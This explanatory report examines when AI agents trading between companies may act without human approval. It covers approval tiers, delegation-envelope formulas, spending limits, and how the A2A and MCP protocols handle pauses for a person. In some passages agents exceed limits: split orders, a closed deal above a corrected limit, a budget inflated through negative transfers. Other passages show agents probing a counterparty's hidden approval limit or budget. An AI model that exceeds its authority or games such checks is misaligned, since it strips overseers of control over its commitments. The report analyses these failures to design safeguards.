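# When an AI agent may act without human review across company boundaries: protocols, standards and rules

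## What does an AI agent need permission for when it deals with another company?

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans, acts through tools and responds to the results. The tools may include a web search, an email account or a company's ordering system, so an agent can check a supplier's stock, negotiate a price and place the order. An order commits the company using the agent, so companies limit what their agents may do alone and list the actions that a person has to approve. Each company sets its own limits, so a transaction between two companies is subject to both sets.

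*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. The model plans, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and starts again. The software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back. The harness can also contain approval checkpoints, which hold an action until a person approves or rejects it.

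The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The deploying company is the organisation that runs the agent and sets its limits. A manufacturer with its own purchasing agent is both. If a travel site runs a booking agent for its customers, the site is the deploying company and each customer is a principal. The counterparty is the other organisation in the transaction, or that organisation's agent. To exchange messages, the two sides need an interoperability protocol, which is a shared format and sequence of messages that lets agents and systems from different makers work together. Two examples are A2A, for traffic between agents, and MCP, for an agent's access to tools and data. A protocol can carry an offer and an acceptance without establishing whether either agent had permission to send them.

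Accounts differ on how often agents already deal with other companies' agents. *Your agents are leaving the building* (Grannis, 2026) presents such collaboration as under way, but Grannis is chief technology officer of Google Cloud, which has an interest in selling it. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, saw mostly tightly scoped agents in mid-2026. In their examples of commercial negotiation, only one side has an agent. Pactum's agents negotiate within set parameters with people who represent Walmart's suppliers. HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates by phone and email with carriers who are still largely human. The consultations were not a survey, but named deployments support the view that only one side has an agent, which makes it the safer starting point.

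Agents can reach agreement with each other. Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026) describes Project Deal, in which the AI developer Anthropic gave 69 employees an agent each. The agents closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, and no human stepped in during the negotiations. But everyone involved worked for Anthropic, which also ran the market, so the experiment did not test whether one company could rely on another's agent.

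### Approval before, veto within a time, checking afterwards

People use "human in the loop" for several different arrangements. The quickest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens when the person does nothing.

Under prior review, a person approves, changes or refuses an action before it takes effect, so an order waits until the reviewer responds. Under a right of veto, the agents agree first, and the deal becomes final at the end of a clearance period unless a principal cancels it. A reviewer who doesn't respond in that period has in effect consented. Checking afterwards means reading the record of orders already placed. The company may then lower the agent's limit or argue with the supplier, but the order stands whether or not anyone reads the record.

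The arrangements also differ in whose cooperation they need. A company can build prior review into its own agent without telling anyone. It cannot create a clearance period alone, because the delay helps only if the supplier holds the goods, or agrees to take them back, until the period ends. Reid and colleagues similarly assign human review of consequential actions to the deploying organisation and clearance periods to the infrastructure that the participants share. They note that human review reduces speed and scale.

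### One order, three companies

Consider an invented case.

- A manufacturer's purchasing agent may commit up to €10,000 an order.
- A supplier's sales agent may quote and sell, but needs a person's approval to give credit to a new customer.
- A haulier's agent may book ordinary loads, but needs a person's approval for hazardous cargo.

The manufacturer wants twelve drums of a flammable solvent from a supplier it has never bought from. The two companies' agents agree on €8,400, payable 30 days after the invoice, and the purchasing agent asks the haulier to collect on Thursday. The order is well within the manufacturer's limit, so its own rule requires no human review. But the supplier requires prior review because it would hand over the goods before being paid, which means giving credit to a new customer. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Could Make Net 30 Obsolete* (2026) notes that 30-day payment still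 dominates corporate trade. The haulier also requires prior review because the solvent is hazardous cargo.

Three separate questions arise here: may the agent act, must a person decide first, and whose person?

An agent may act only if it has the authority to do so. The purchasing agent has the authority to place an €8,400 order but not a €12,000 one. A limit stated only as an amount doesn't settle whether a manager could approve the larger order for the agent to place or would have to place it personally.

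A sale can require human approval for reasons other than price. The sales agent has authority to sell the solvent, but it must wait for approval because the manufacturer wants to buy on credit. If the manufacturer offered to pay in advance, the agent could sell the same drums at the same price without approval from anyone at the supplier.

The last question doesn't arise under a purely internal rule. Even if the manufacturer's purchasing manager approves the order, the supplier's credit manager must still decide whether to extend the credit, because it puts the supplier's money at risk. Neither manager can accept hazardous cargo for the haulier. A message that reads "a human approved this" is therefore of little use to the haulier's agent unless it also shows which human, at which company, approved what.

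An agent needs permission to share information as well as to spend money. Suppose the credit manager asks for the manufacturer's latest accounts before deciding. The purchasing agent's spending limit doesn't establish whether it may send confidential figures to a company the manufacturer has never dealt with.

### What a company loses as common governance thins out

How far a company's controls reach depends on what governs the agents on both sides. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote their analysis for the Australian government. It is the first publication of the country's AI Safety Institute, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026). They sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

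Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. If the manufacturer, the supplier and the haulier were departments of one firm, that firm could write one approval rule for all three agents, read all their logs and stop any of them. But Reid and colleagues count any unit of governing authority as an organisation, so two divisions of one firm may count as separate organisations if their interests diverge.

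*Federated governance* covers several organisations that accept common rules, either by mutual agreement or as a platform's terms of entry. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a shorter summary, compares it to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because a shared framework covers both. Each company still governs its own agent but has no direct control over the others. The agreement can restore some of that control, for instance by defining terms, requiring joint tests and naming an arbitrator. Common technical systems can restore some too, such as a shared identity scheme or a log that no participant can secretly alter. If our three companies traded through such an exchange, it could require each agent to declare that a person's approval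 was still outstanding.

*Open environments* have no common authority. The purchasing agent might find the supplier through a web search, with no contract or platform connecting them. The company also loses the mediator. No one has the authority to issue identities to all agents, so the sales agent may be unable to tell which company, if any, the purchasing agent represents.

| Control | One organisation governs all agents | Several organisations share rules | No common authority |
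|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the other agent | Yes | Only what the agreement obliges participants to disclose | No |
| Reconstruct what happened | From the company's own logs | Only if the participants' logs and identities join up | Own side only, unless the other side has adopted compatible standards |
| Test the agents together | Yes | In joint exercises | Only against simulated counterparties |
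| Stop the other agent | Yes | Through the platform or agreement, if it provides for this | No |
| Undo a completed action | Often, by restoring an earlier state | With the counterparty's consent, in a clearance period or through a dispute process | With the counterparty's consent or through the law |

In every tier, the company keeps control of its own agent, including whom it may deal with and for how much. Reid and colleagues see two ways to use that control in open environments. A company can limit the agent's tools and goals so that it can do little harm, or it can let a more capable agent deal only with others that demonstrably follow the same voluntary standards. The second option depends on registries and credential issuers that are largely immature.

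They also say that a company enters a tier by deciding where to deploy its agent. Their own warning to deployers seems to conflict with this. A company may build a service agent for human callers, treat it as an internal system, and then find that a customer or supplier is using an agent to call it. The company's agent is then dealing with one the company does not govern, even though the company has changed nothing.

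### Why an internal approval rule does not carry over

Vertice (2026), which sells a negotiation agent for software purchases, lets customers choose whether the agent runs the whole negotiation or a person reviews each round. In both cases, the agent drafts messages in the customer's own voice, learned from earlier emails, so a supplier reading them has no evident way to tell which option the customer chose.

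Buyers also change these settings over time. Vladimir Keil, chief executive of the procurement start-up Lio, says his customers begin by confirming every step of a negotiation and later let the agent negotiate alone, first on purchases of thousands of dollars and eventually on hundreds of thousands, according to 鲍 in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*. These are vendors' accounts of their own products and don't prove how well the agents negotiate, but they do show that a supplier who learned a buyer's limit could not rely on it a few months later.

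An agent that cannot check whether a request is authorised is likely to assume that it is. Reid and colleagues point out that developers do not generally train language models to question the authority behind an instruction, and that agents tend to treat a request from another agent as sanctioned. A shared message format only partly solves this, since the two companies may interpret even a field labelled "authorised" differently.

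A supplier needs to know only whether the purchasing agent may place this order now and whether anyone still has to approve it. Publishing the whole rule would also reveal, for example, that the agent can spend up to €10,000, which the supplier could use to negotiate a higher price. Reid and colleagues list a technique that limits disclosure in this way: an agent proves a claim such as "sufficient funds" without revealing the account balance.

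The harder obstacle is what they call cross-boundary irreversibility. Once an agent has made a binding commitment to another organisation, or sent it data, the agent's own organisation cannot undo that alone. It has to rely on the counterparty's cooperation, a contractual dispute process or the law, all of which run at human speed or slower. Meanwhile, the counterparty acts on the commitment by shipping goods, setting stock aside or engaging its own subcontractors.

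In one example, a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, and the agent negotiates with a seller's agent for several days. Partway through, the person responsible notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, and it closes the deal above the new limit. Both the mistake and the obvious fix, checking the authority again at the moment of commitment, are internal to the buyer's company. Once the deal has closed, though, the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. A confirmation step before the final commitment would have caught the error, and a cooling-off period would have left time to cancel.

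The server purchase is a hypothetical example, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge that data on real agent failures are scarce. But the same problem can arise with human employees, whose authority can also change between the quotation and the signature. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources likewise acknowledges that none of the failures in the analysis is entirely new, but says that with agents they happen faster, on a larger scale and with fewer chances for a person to catch them.

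The solvent order can go wrong without anyone making a mistake. Suppose the haulier's safety manager approves the load on Tuesday, and the haulier assigns a lorry and turns away another job. On Wednesday the supplier's credit manager refuses the credit. All three agents have stayed within their limits and both reviewers have done their work, but the haulier has a lorry with nothing to carry and a claim against somebody. Each company had a rule for when its own agent had to stop, but none of these rules covered when the haulier could safely start relying on the order.

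The cost of such a gap can fall on the party that never saw the rule. Exame's *Seu próximo cliente não vai marcar reunião* (2026) describes an arrangement between the card network Visa and OpenAI that lets agents pay suppliers. The buyer sets spending limits, supplier restrictions and approval rules. Card dispute rules treat the agent's purchase like any other online sale, so the seller bears most of the risk if the buyer contests the charge. A seller without records of what the two sides offered, accepted and delivered will probably lose the dispute.

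## How can the line between acting alone and asking a person be written as a rule?

To draw this line, a company can either give the whole agent a level of autonomy, such as "acts only with approval", or list conditions and test each action against them. Levels are shorter and easier to explain. But no single level describes the supplier's sales agent in the solvent case, because it can sell on its own when a customer pays in advance but needs approval when a customer wants credit.

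### Levels for a whole agent

Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, propose a five-level scale for companies that deploy agents.

| Level | Name | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assist | Find, summarise and present information, without recommending a course of action |
| 1 | Recommend | Analyse and recommend, while a person decides and acts |
| 2 | Act with approval | Prepare actions alone, but carry out each consequential external action only after a person approves it |
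| 3 | Bounded autonomous | Carry out a defined class of consequential actions without individual approval, and escalate at set boundaries |
| 4 | High-authority autonomous | Coordinate broader tasks under supervision, without routine approval of individual actions |

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses separate scales for what an agent can do and what a company permits it to do. Reviewers first rate the agent's capability from C1 to C5, which limits the level they can allow. They then choose an allowed level, from A1 to A5, according to the possible harm, whether people can reverse the agent's actions and who will answer for them. This level may be much lower than the agent's capability. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company has to redesign the application.

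Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil describe two of the company's systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out a whole repair (C4), but the company runs it at A3, where a person approves consequential actions, because a badly judged repair can corrupt other systems that use the data. The other answers engineers' questions about oil wells. It could act under supervision (C3) but only gives advice (A2), because installing wrongly sized equipment down a well is irreversible. Zheng and colleagues explain how ExxonMobil chose these levels but don't measure how many accidents the lower levels prevented.

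The two scales also use the same number for different things. At level 3 in *AI-GRACE*, an agent acts without individual approval. At A3 on the other scale, it usually needs approval, but may act without it if someone can reverse the action or limit the damage. A supplier who hears that a buyer's agent is "at level 3" therefore doesn't know whether anyone has looked at the order.

Cuneo and colleagues treat the level only as a summary. The binding document is their Agent Operating Envelope, which lists permitted and prohibited actions, required approvals, and the accounts, data, tools and counterparties the permission covers. When a workflow mixes several kinds of action, each kind keeps its own conditions. In their fictional example, a bank's assistant reads a client's bills without asking, but the client must approve every payment, and a change of payee cancels the approval. They have not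 yet tested whether the method improves companies' decisions.

### Conditions for each action

In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) define the boundary as the set of decisions about what people may delegate to a system, under what authority and oversight, and how control returns to a person. They object that developers bury these decisions in prompts and tool settings, and propose a written policy that sorts actions, rather than agents, into three tiers: those the agent may take alone, those it may propose but not carry out until a person approves, and those it may never take. A hospital agent might be allowed to read a patient's chart alone and draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, but never to sign the discharge order.

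A spending limit alone leaves unclear whether the agent may place a larger order if a person approves it. If the manufacturer puts orders above €10,000 in the approval tier, a manager can approve a €12,000 order and the agent can place it. If the manufacturer prohibits the agent from placing such orders, the manager has to place the order personally. *Provable Authority* (2026) allows larger payments with approval. Its example agent can pay up to $5,000 alone, and two people must approve its proposal to pay a new vendor $50,000. Their approval covers that payment only, and the agent's own limit stays at $5,000.

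Arora and colleagues developed their tiers with advice from two practitioners and have yet to test them on working systems. They draw on guidance from OpenAI, which ties an agent's risk to write access, irreversibility, permissions and money. For orders between companies, five conditions are practical:

- Amount: in *Think Before You Act* (2026), a procurement agent sends a $45,000 order to the supply chain manager because it exceeds a $10,000 threshold and nobody could reverse it.
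- Reversibility: IMDA, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, gives irreversible actions as an example of where a workflow needs human approval. The test often needs a date, because a supplier may accept cancellations only until it ships the goods.
- Data: the agent may send a delivery address but not the company's unpublished accounts.
- Counterparty: the agent may deal only with suppliers on an approved list. When the agent in *Think Before You Act* is about to contact an unlisted supplier, it switches to a listed one, so failing a condition need not take up a person's time.
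- Novelty: an action unlike earlier ones goes to a person. Software can't test this until someone defines it, for instance as a customer's first order or a quantity more than double the previous maximum.

Reid and colleagues recommend human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. But every order between companies is external, so a company that applied the list literally would have a person review every order. It needs to use the other four conditions to decide which orders a person should review.

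The agent must also use the limit in force when it acts. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of workplace agents, includes a case in which a supervisor asks an agent to approve an $86,400 payment if it is within her limit. The first policy file the agent is likely to open gives the limit as $100,000, but a separate notice reduced it to $50,000 four days earlier. The agent should register the payment without approving it and tell the supervisor that it must go to the finance manager.

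### The delegation envelope

A delegation envelope is the set of actions an agent may take without asking. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, define it in two ways. Without its time subscripts, the deterministic definition is:

$$D(K)=\{a\in A:\ \sigma(a)\wedge\epsilon(a)\wedge\pi(a)\wedge\iota(a)\}$$

Here $A$ is the set of actions available to the agent, $K$ is the company's specification of the task, and $\wedge$ means "and". Each Greek letter is a predicate, a test that an action either passes or fails. Armesto and Kolb's example is an agent that rebooks an employee's trip after a vendor moves a meeting:

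- $\sigma$, the semantic predicate, tests whether the action does what the person asked. The new flight must arrive before the meeting.
- $\epsilon$, the evidentiary predicate, tests whether the agent used acceptable information, such as the current travel policy and seat availability less than 15 minutes old.
- $\pi$, the procedural predicate, tests the method. The agent has to check the policy before it holds a fare.
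- $\iota$, the institutional predicate, tests authority. The agent may act alone only if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than 200.

An action has to pass all four. A perfectly chosen flight with a fare increase of 201 is outside the envelope.

Armesto and Kolb say that an agent should act inside the envelope, ask at its boundary, and escalate or abstain outside it. But the formula only separates inside from outside, so if the manufacturer wants its agent to ask about prices close to the €10,000 limit, it has to define "close" itself, perhaps as anything above €9,500.

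Some tests depend on judgement, such as whether a vague request for "more solvent" covers twelve drums. The probabilistic definition allows for this:

$$D^{\alpha}(K)=\{a\in A:\ \Pr[\sigma(a)\wedge\epsilon(a)\wedge\pi(a)\wedge\iota(a)\mid h,K]\ge\alpha(R(a))\}$$

The left side of the inequality is the estimated probability that the action passes all four tests, given the specification and the interaction history $h$. $R(a)$ is the severity of the action, and $\alpha$ is the threshold, which may rise but never falls as severity increases.

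Suppose a company sets the threshold at 0.90 for small orders and 0.99 for large ones. An agent that estimates a 0.95 chance that it has authority places a small order alone but has to ask a person about a large one.

The paper doesn't explain how to choose the thresholds. One simple way is to compare the cost of a review with the expected cost of skipping it. If a review costs $c$, an unauthorised order costs $L$ and the estimated chance of authority is $p$, acting alone is no more expensive when $(1-p)L\le c$, or:

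$$p\ge 1-\frac{c}{L}$$

If a review costs €20, the threshold is 0.90 when a mistake would cost €200 and 0.99 when it would cost €2,000. This assumes that reviewers catch every mistake and that the agent's estimates are accurate. Even with accurate estimates, about 50 of every 1,000 orders rated at 0.95 would lack authority. Armesto and Kolb acknowledge that the estimates can be miscalibrated or gamed, and they report no experiment. Fixed tests therefore make sense for amounts and approved suppliers, with estimates kept for questions that need judgement.

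### Combining several companies' rules

Armesto and Kolb define an envelope for one organisation. The extension to several companies that follows is this report's own illustration.

Each company checks the proposed action against its own rule and answers "allow", "review" or "refuse". A single refusal stops the action. If nobody refuses, each company that answered "review" puts the action to its own person, and it goes ahead only when all of those people have approved the same terms. The agents can complete an order without anyone's involvement only if it falls inside all the envelopes. For the manufacturer, supplier and haulier, that is:

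$$D_{\text{joint}}=D_M\cap D_S\cap D_H$$

Adding another company can shrink this set but never enlarge it, so no company can give away another's permission.

*AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, combines rules in the opposite way. A payment can go ahead if any one of the agent's policies allows it. This makes sense inside one company, where each policy is a separate grant, such as permission to pay one vendor up to a fixed sum. Between companies, it would let a payment within the manufacturer's spending limit go ahead even if it broke the supplier's credit rule.

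Now consider an €8,000 order for a non-hazardous cleaning fluid. The manufacturer is a new customer and wants 30 days to pay.

| Company | Relevant rule | Answer | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The agent may spend up to €10,000 an order | Allow | Nobody |
| Supplier | Credit for a new customer needs approval | Review | The supplier's credit manager |
| Haulier | The agent may book ordinary loads | Allow | Nobody |

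The order waits for the credit manager. If the manufacturer offers to pay in advance, all three answers become "allow". If the haulier refuses to deliver to the address, the order stops even if the credit manager would have agreed.

Agents may keep negotiating during a review, so two approvers could end up approving different terms. In *Provable Compliance* (2026), when a payment needs two approvers, both must approve the same digest, a short code calculated from the exact contents of the transaction. If the supplier's credit manager agreed to 30 days and the manufacturer then asked for 60, the digest would change and the manager would have to decide again.

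The combined rule also prevents the wasted lorry in the solvent case, because the haulier doesn't commit one until the credit manager has answered. But the companies have to wait for the slowest reviewer, and by the time that reviewer answers, the haulier may have no lorry free on Thursday.

Combining estimates is harder than combining answers. Suppose each company puts the chance that its own side has authority at 0.95. If the three estimates are independent, the chance that all three have authority is:

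$$0.95\times0.95\times0.95\approx0.86$$

Each company alone meets a threshold of 0.90, but the transaction as a whole does not. For a joint 0.90, each would need about 0.966. This calculation treats the agents' errors as independent, which is doubtful. Reid and colleagues expect counterparties to use the same commercial providers and models, so their agents may make the same mistake. Depending on how the errors overlap, the joint figure could be from 0.85 to 0.95.

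A supplier has little way of checking how a stranger's agent arrived at 0.95, so it is more practical for each company to handle uncertainty internally and send only one of the three answers. But the joint risk remains, so companies should set stricter thresholds for costly shared transactions than for actions that affect only themselves.

### Orders split to stay below the limit

An agent with a limit of €10,000 per order can buy €24,000 of goods in three orders of €8,000. In *Compositional Policy Violations*, Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) describe a company that allows its agent to spend up to $100 a purchase and $250 a day. The agent makes three purchases of $90, each within the purchase limit, but together they cost $270. This can happen without any attempt to evade the rule, if the agent buys things as the need arises. A more accurate check on single purchases wouldn't help,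 because no purchase exceeds the daily limit on its own.

Armesto and Kolb deal with this by adding a condition on the whole sequence:

$$D^*=\{(a_1,\dots,a_k):\ a_j\in D_j\text{ for every }j,\text{ and }G(a_1,\dots,a_k)\}$$

Each action must be inside its own envelope, and the whole sequence must also pass the test $G$. This test can cover total spending, the order of the steps and the separation of duties, such as a rule that the same person can't both draft and approve a payment.

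For spending, the remedy is a running total. The agent in *Provable Compliance* may pay up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month, and the system reserves the money before each payment. Otherwise, it could approve two simultaneous orders against the same remaining €8,000. *AESP* also counts reservations, and it uses rolling totals, so an agent can't double its allowance by buying just before and just after midnight.

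Splitting can also happen across agents. In *Concordat* (2026), software for coordinating agents, any amount that one agent gives another is deducted from the giver's own budget. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by giving another agent a negative amount. The next version fixed this.

The manufacturer and the supplier need to track different totals. Only the manufacturer knows what its agents are buying elsewhere, so only it can enforce its overall spending limit. The supplier needs to track how much credit it has given each customer. Three €8,000 orders on credit put €24,000 at risk, and the credit manager's approval of the first shouldn't count as approval of the others.

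A single order can also grow after the check. Kurady and colleagues give an insurance example in which a manager must see any application with more than $250,000 in past losses. The system checks an application showing $210,000 and lets it through. A later document adds $75,000 in losses, but the system doesn't repeat the check. Similarly, a €9,800 order can be under a €10,000 limit when it is checked, before the supplier adds €400 for freight. The agent has to recalculate the total just before it commits.

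A running limit will also block purchases. *APEX* (2026) tested agents paying for online services. A spending policy cut total spending by 27.3%, but only 52.8% of requests succeeded because the system blocked those that went over budget. These figures don't separate wasteful requests from useful ones. Reservations can block purchases too, because while an €8,000 order waits three days for a credit decision, the agent can't spend that part of its allowance elsewhere.

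### A supplier that finds the limit

Suppose the supplier would sell the solvent for €8,400 but learns that the manufacturer's agent can spend €10,000 without asking a person. The supplier could quote €9,900, and the manufacturer would pay €1,500 more without any of its managers seeing the price.

Negotiation researchers usually keep secret a related figure, the reservation price, which is the most a buyer would pay. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, instructs the buyer's agent never to reveal it. An approval limit doesn't show how much the buyer would pay, since a manager might agree to €12,000 for the solvent or think it worth only €9,000. But a supplier who knows the limit knows which prices a manager won't review.

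Disclosing only the answer for the order in question does not fully protect the limit, because a supplier can work it out by asking repeatedly. If the supplier knows that the limit is below €20,000, it can ask about an order at €10,000, then at €5,000 or €15,000 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Eight answers narrow the limit to a range of less than €80.

Agents can also learn to look for such figures in conversation. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes training a seller's agent against buyers with hidden budgets. Every buyer first offered 25% to 30% of the list price, whatever its budget, so the seller had to probe for more information in later messages.

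The manufacturer can make probing harder by answering only offers that bind the supplier and by limiting how many it will consider. It can also send a random share of smaller orders to a person, so that a review no longer proves the price exceeded the limit. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend keeping the triggers for automatic brakes on shared resources secret from participants, in case their agents game them.

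Secrecy makes trade slower and less predictable. Random reviews take up managers' time on orders the agent could have placed alone. An honest supplier can't tell which orders will have to wait, so it can't lower a €10,200 quote to €9,990 to avoid a delay. A reasonable compromise is to publish conditions that are hard to exploit, such as "new customers who want credit must wait for approval", and keep the amounts private.

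### Words that each side reads differently

A manufacturer's agent may mark an order "authorised" to mean that the price is within its limit. The supplier's agent may take the word as a promise to pay, and the haulier's agent may assume a person has checked the load. All three can use the same message format correctly and still ship goods that nobody has reviewed.

Reid and colleagues recommend that companies agree on the meaning of terms such as "delivery", "place order" and "authorise payment". It is even safer to replace "authorised" with separate statements of which company gave permission, for which action and up to what amount, whether a person approved it, and when the permission expires.

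They also suggest that both agents send a structured acknowledgement of the terms before either commits. The acknowledgement has to spell out the consequences to reveal a misunderstanding. If it says "Twelve drums, €8,000, payment due on 14 November", the other agent can correct a wrong detail, whereas two agents can both repeat "authorised" and still disagree about what it means.

Agreeing on a vocabulary takes time, and every company has to update its software when a definition changes. In an open environment, no common authority can settle the definitions. More precise messages also make limits harder to hide. If orders above €10,000 arrive with a purchasing manager's approval and smaller ones don't, the supplier will soon work out the limit.

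## What do A2A and MCP do when an agent needs a person?

A2A (Agent2Agent) and MCP (the Model Context Protocol) can both pause work until an answer or an approval arrives, but neither specifies when an agent must stop for a person or which company's person must decide. A2A connects agents to each other and MCP connects an agent to tools, so a supplier can open its ordering system to customers' agents either as an agent they can negotiate with or as a tool they can call.

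Google started A2A in April 2025 and in June handed it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, according to THE Journal's *Linux Foundation Adopts Protocol for AI Agent Interoperability* (2025). Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. In December 2025 it contributed MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation (2025), a body within the Linux Foundation. Axios reported in *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) that A2A moved to the same body in August 2026.

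A2A reached version 1.0.0 in March 2026 and 1.0.1 in May, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). AGNTCY offers an identity service for agents, so it has an interest in pointing out what A2A lacks, but the paper quotes the A2A specification at length. MCP revisions have dates instead of version numbers, and the current one is 2026-07-28.

### An order as an A2A task

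In the €8,000 order for cleaning fluid, the manufacturer is a new customer that wants 30 days to pay. Its purchasing agent is the A2A client, which makes requests, and the supplier's sales agent is the server, which does the work.

The purchasing agent first reads the supplier's agent card, a file that describes the sales agent. It lists the agent's provider, its skills and the ways a client can log in, such as OAuth, a standard for granting limited access to an online service. The supplier can sign the card so that customers can check which web domain it came from. But A2A has no standard field on the card for stating when the agent must wait for a person. The supplier can write "new customers who want credit need approval" in a skill's description, but the customer's software may misinterpret it.

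The purchasing agent then sends its order. Without the identifiers, the message might look like this:

```json
{
  "parts": [{
    "text": "Cleaning fluid, €8,000 in total, payment 30 days after invoice"
  }]
}
```

The client has no field for specifying which skill it wants to use. AGNTCY points out that the receiving agent has to infer the skill from the content, so a rule such as "credit sales need approval" works only if the sales agent recognises the order as a credit sale.

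For anything longer than a quick reply, the sales agent opens a task, A2A's record of a piece of work, and gives it an identifier. A task can be in one of eight states, not counting "unknown".

| State | Meaning in A2A | In the credit order |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The agent has acknowledged the task | The supplier has received the order |
| Working | The agent is processing the task | The sales agent checks stock and price |
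| Input required | The agent needs more "user input" | The supplier asks for a company registration number |
| Auth required | The agent needs authentication | The supplier asks the buyer to log in |
| Completed | The task has finished successfully | The supplier confirms the order |
| Rejected | The agent has decided not to do the task | The supplier refuses credit |
| Failed | The task has ended with an error | The ordering system breaks down |
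| Canceled | The task has ended before completion | The manufacturer withdraws the order |

The task stops for outside help in only two of these states, "input required" and "auth required", and both ask the client for something. But the person this order needs is the supplier's own credit manager. A2A has no state for "waiting for a person on our side", so the natural choice is to leave the task at "working" while the manager decides:

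```json
{
  "id": "order-17",
  "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_WORKING" }
}
```

The manufacturer can't tell from this whether software is checking the stock or the order will sit in a manager's inbox until Monday. The sales agent may attach an explanation, but A2A doesn't require one. The specification also warns clients against relying on messages for critical information, since a client that loses its connection may miss some messages.

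The choice of state also affects how the purchasing agent should wait. By default, an A2A request stays open until the task ends or reaches one of the two states that require something from the client. If the task stays at "working" for two days, the request stays open for those two days. The purchasing agent should therefore ask for an immediate reply and then either check the task periodically or register for notifications.

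If the credit manager agrees, the sales agent marks the task "completed" and attaches the order confirmation. If the manager refuses, the task becomes "rejected", as it would if the sales agent had declined without asking anyone. The manufacturer doesn't learn whether a person has considered its case, which it would want to know before asking for a review.

A2A lets the client ask to cancel a task in progress but doesn't guarantee that the cancellation will succeed. It has no clearance period after completion, so companies that want one have to agree on it themselves.

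The haulier's delivery is a separate task on a separate server. The purchasing agent can mention the supplier's task in its message to the haulier's agent, but that agent would need access to the supplier's server to look it up. Nothing in A2A makes the delivery task wait for the supplier's task, so the purchasing agent has to delay the booking on its own.

### Who may answer for the buyer

Suppose the supplier also wants the manufacturer to accept a charge for late payment. The sales agent sets the task to "input required" and asks. The purchasing agent resumes the task by sending a message with the same task identifier:

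```json
{
  "taskId": "order-17",
  "role": "ROLE_USER",
  "parts": [{ "text": "Approved" }]
}
```

A2A permits a reply that the agent wrote alone as well as one sent after a manager approved the charge. The label "user" on an A2A message means only that the message came from the client, which the specification defines as "an application or agent". A2A's goals include support for work that "may involve human-in-the-loop scenarios", which allows human involvement without requiring it.

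A2A uses the same state to request a missing detail or a missing approval, so the purchasing agent has to work out from the text which one the supplier wants. Often the agent should answer without asking a person. In *A2A protocol*, a post on Google's developer forum, a booking agent uses this state to ask how many people are travelling, which no manager needs to approve.

"Auth required" looks like the better fit for approvals, but its definition is unclear. A2A's list of states and Google Cloud's *REST Resource* both describe it as a need for authentication (proving who you are). AGNTCY treats it as a need for authorisation (permission to do something), and gives the example of an agent that stops because restarting a payment system in production requires approval. Two suppliers could therefore read the same specification and choose different states for the same request.

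Whichever reading a supplier adopts, the client has to obtain what is missing. If the purchasing agent is working for a planning agent at the manufacturer, it can pass the request up by putting its own task into "auth required". AGNTCY expects such a chain to end with a person. But if the missing item is a credential that the manufacturer's systems issue automatically, nobody looks at the order. The request also goes up the buyer's side, so it doesn't reach the supplier's credit manager.

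A2A also doesn't define what an approval covers. AGNTCY quotes a passage from the working draft, which is newer than the current release, that leaves the scope, form, validity and revocation of an approval to the implementation, the credential issuer or an extension. Under the draft, an agent must not treat the change to "auth required" as permission for any particular operation, or assume that a credential obtained in this state covers later messages in the same task.

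Because of that second prohibition, the supplier can't assume that an approval still holds after the terms change. It needs its own rule for deciding when an approval still applies.

Extensions can supply such a rule. An experimental A2A extension lets the server require verifiable credentials from the client during a task, which at least gives the answer a defined form.

### MCP's wording on human approval

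If the supplier offers its ordering system through MCP, the manufacturer's agent connects to the supplier's server and calls a tool on it:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "place_order",
    "arguments": {
      "item": "cleaning fluid",
      "total_eur": 8000,
      "payment_days": 30
    }
  }
}
```

This request is easier to check than the A2A message because it names the tool and lists the price and payment period as separate values. Either company's software can test those values against a rule before the order takes effect.

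Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, recommends human oversight. A person SHOULD always be involved, "with the ability to deny tool invocations". Applications SHOULD also show confirmation prompts, and clients SHOULD ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. The page lets developers choose the form of user interaction.

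A2A takes the meanings of the capitalized words from RFC 2119, a short document on the wording of internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement, so a client that breaks one doesn't conform to the specification. SHOULD marks a recommendation, and a client can depart from it and still conform if the developer has a good reason and has weighed the consequences.

So a purchasing agent that places orders overnight with nobody watching may conform to MCP. Its developer ought to have a reason for leaving out human review, but MCP has no field for stating one. The supplier sees the same request whether or not a person saw the order, and can't tell which happened from a claim that the agent complies with MCP.

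A client that gives a person "the ability to deny" an order may still not provide prior review. If a manager has a stop button but is away, the order goes through anyway. The recommendation that applications show confirmation prompts comes closer to prior review, and it isn't limited to certain operations, but it is still only a SHOULD. The separate advice to clients covers only "sensitive" operations, and each developer must decide whether an €8,000 order is sensitive.

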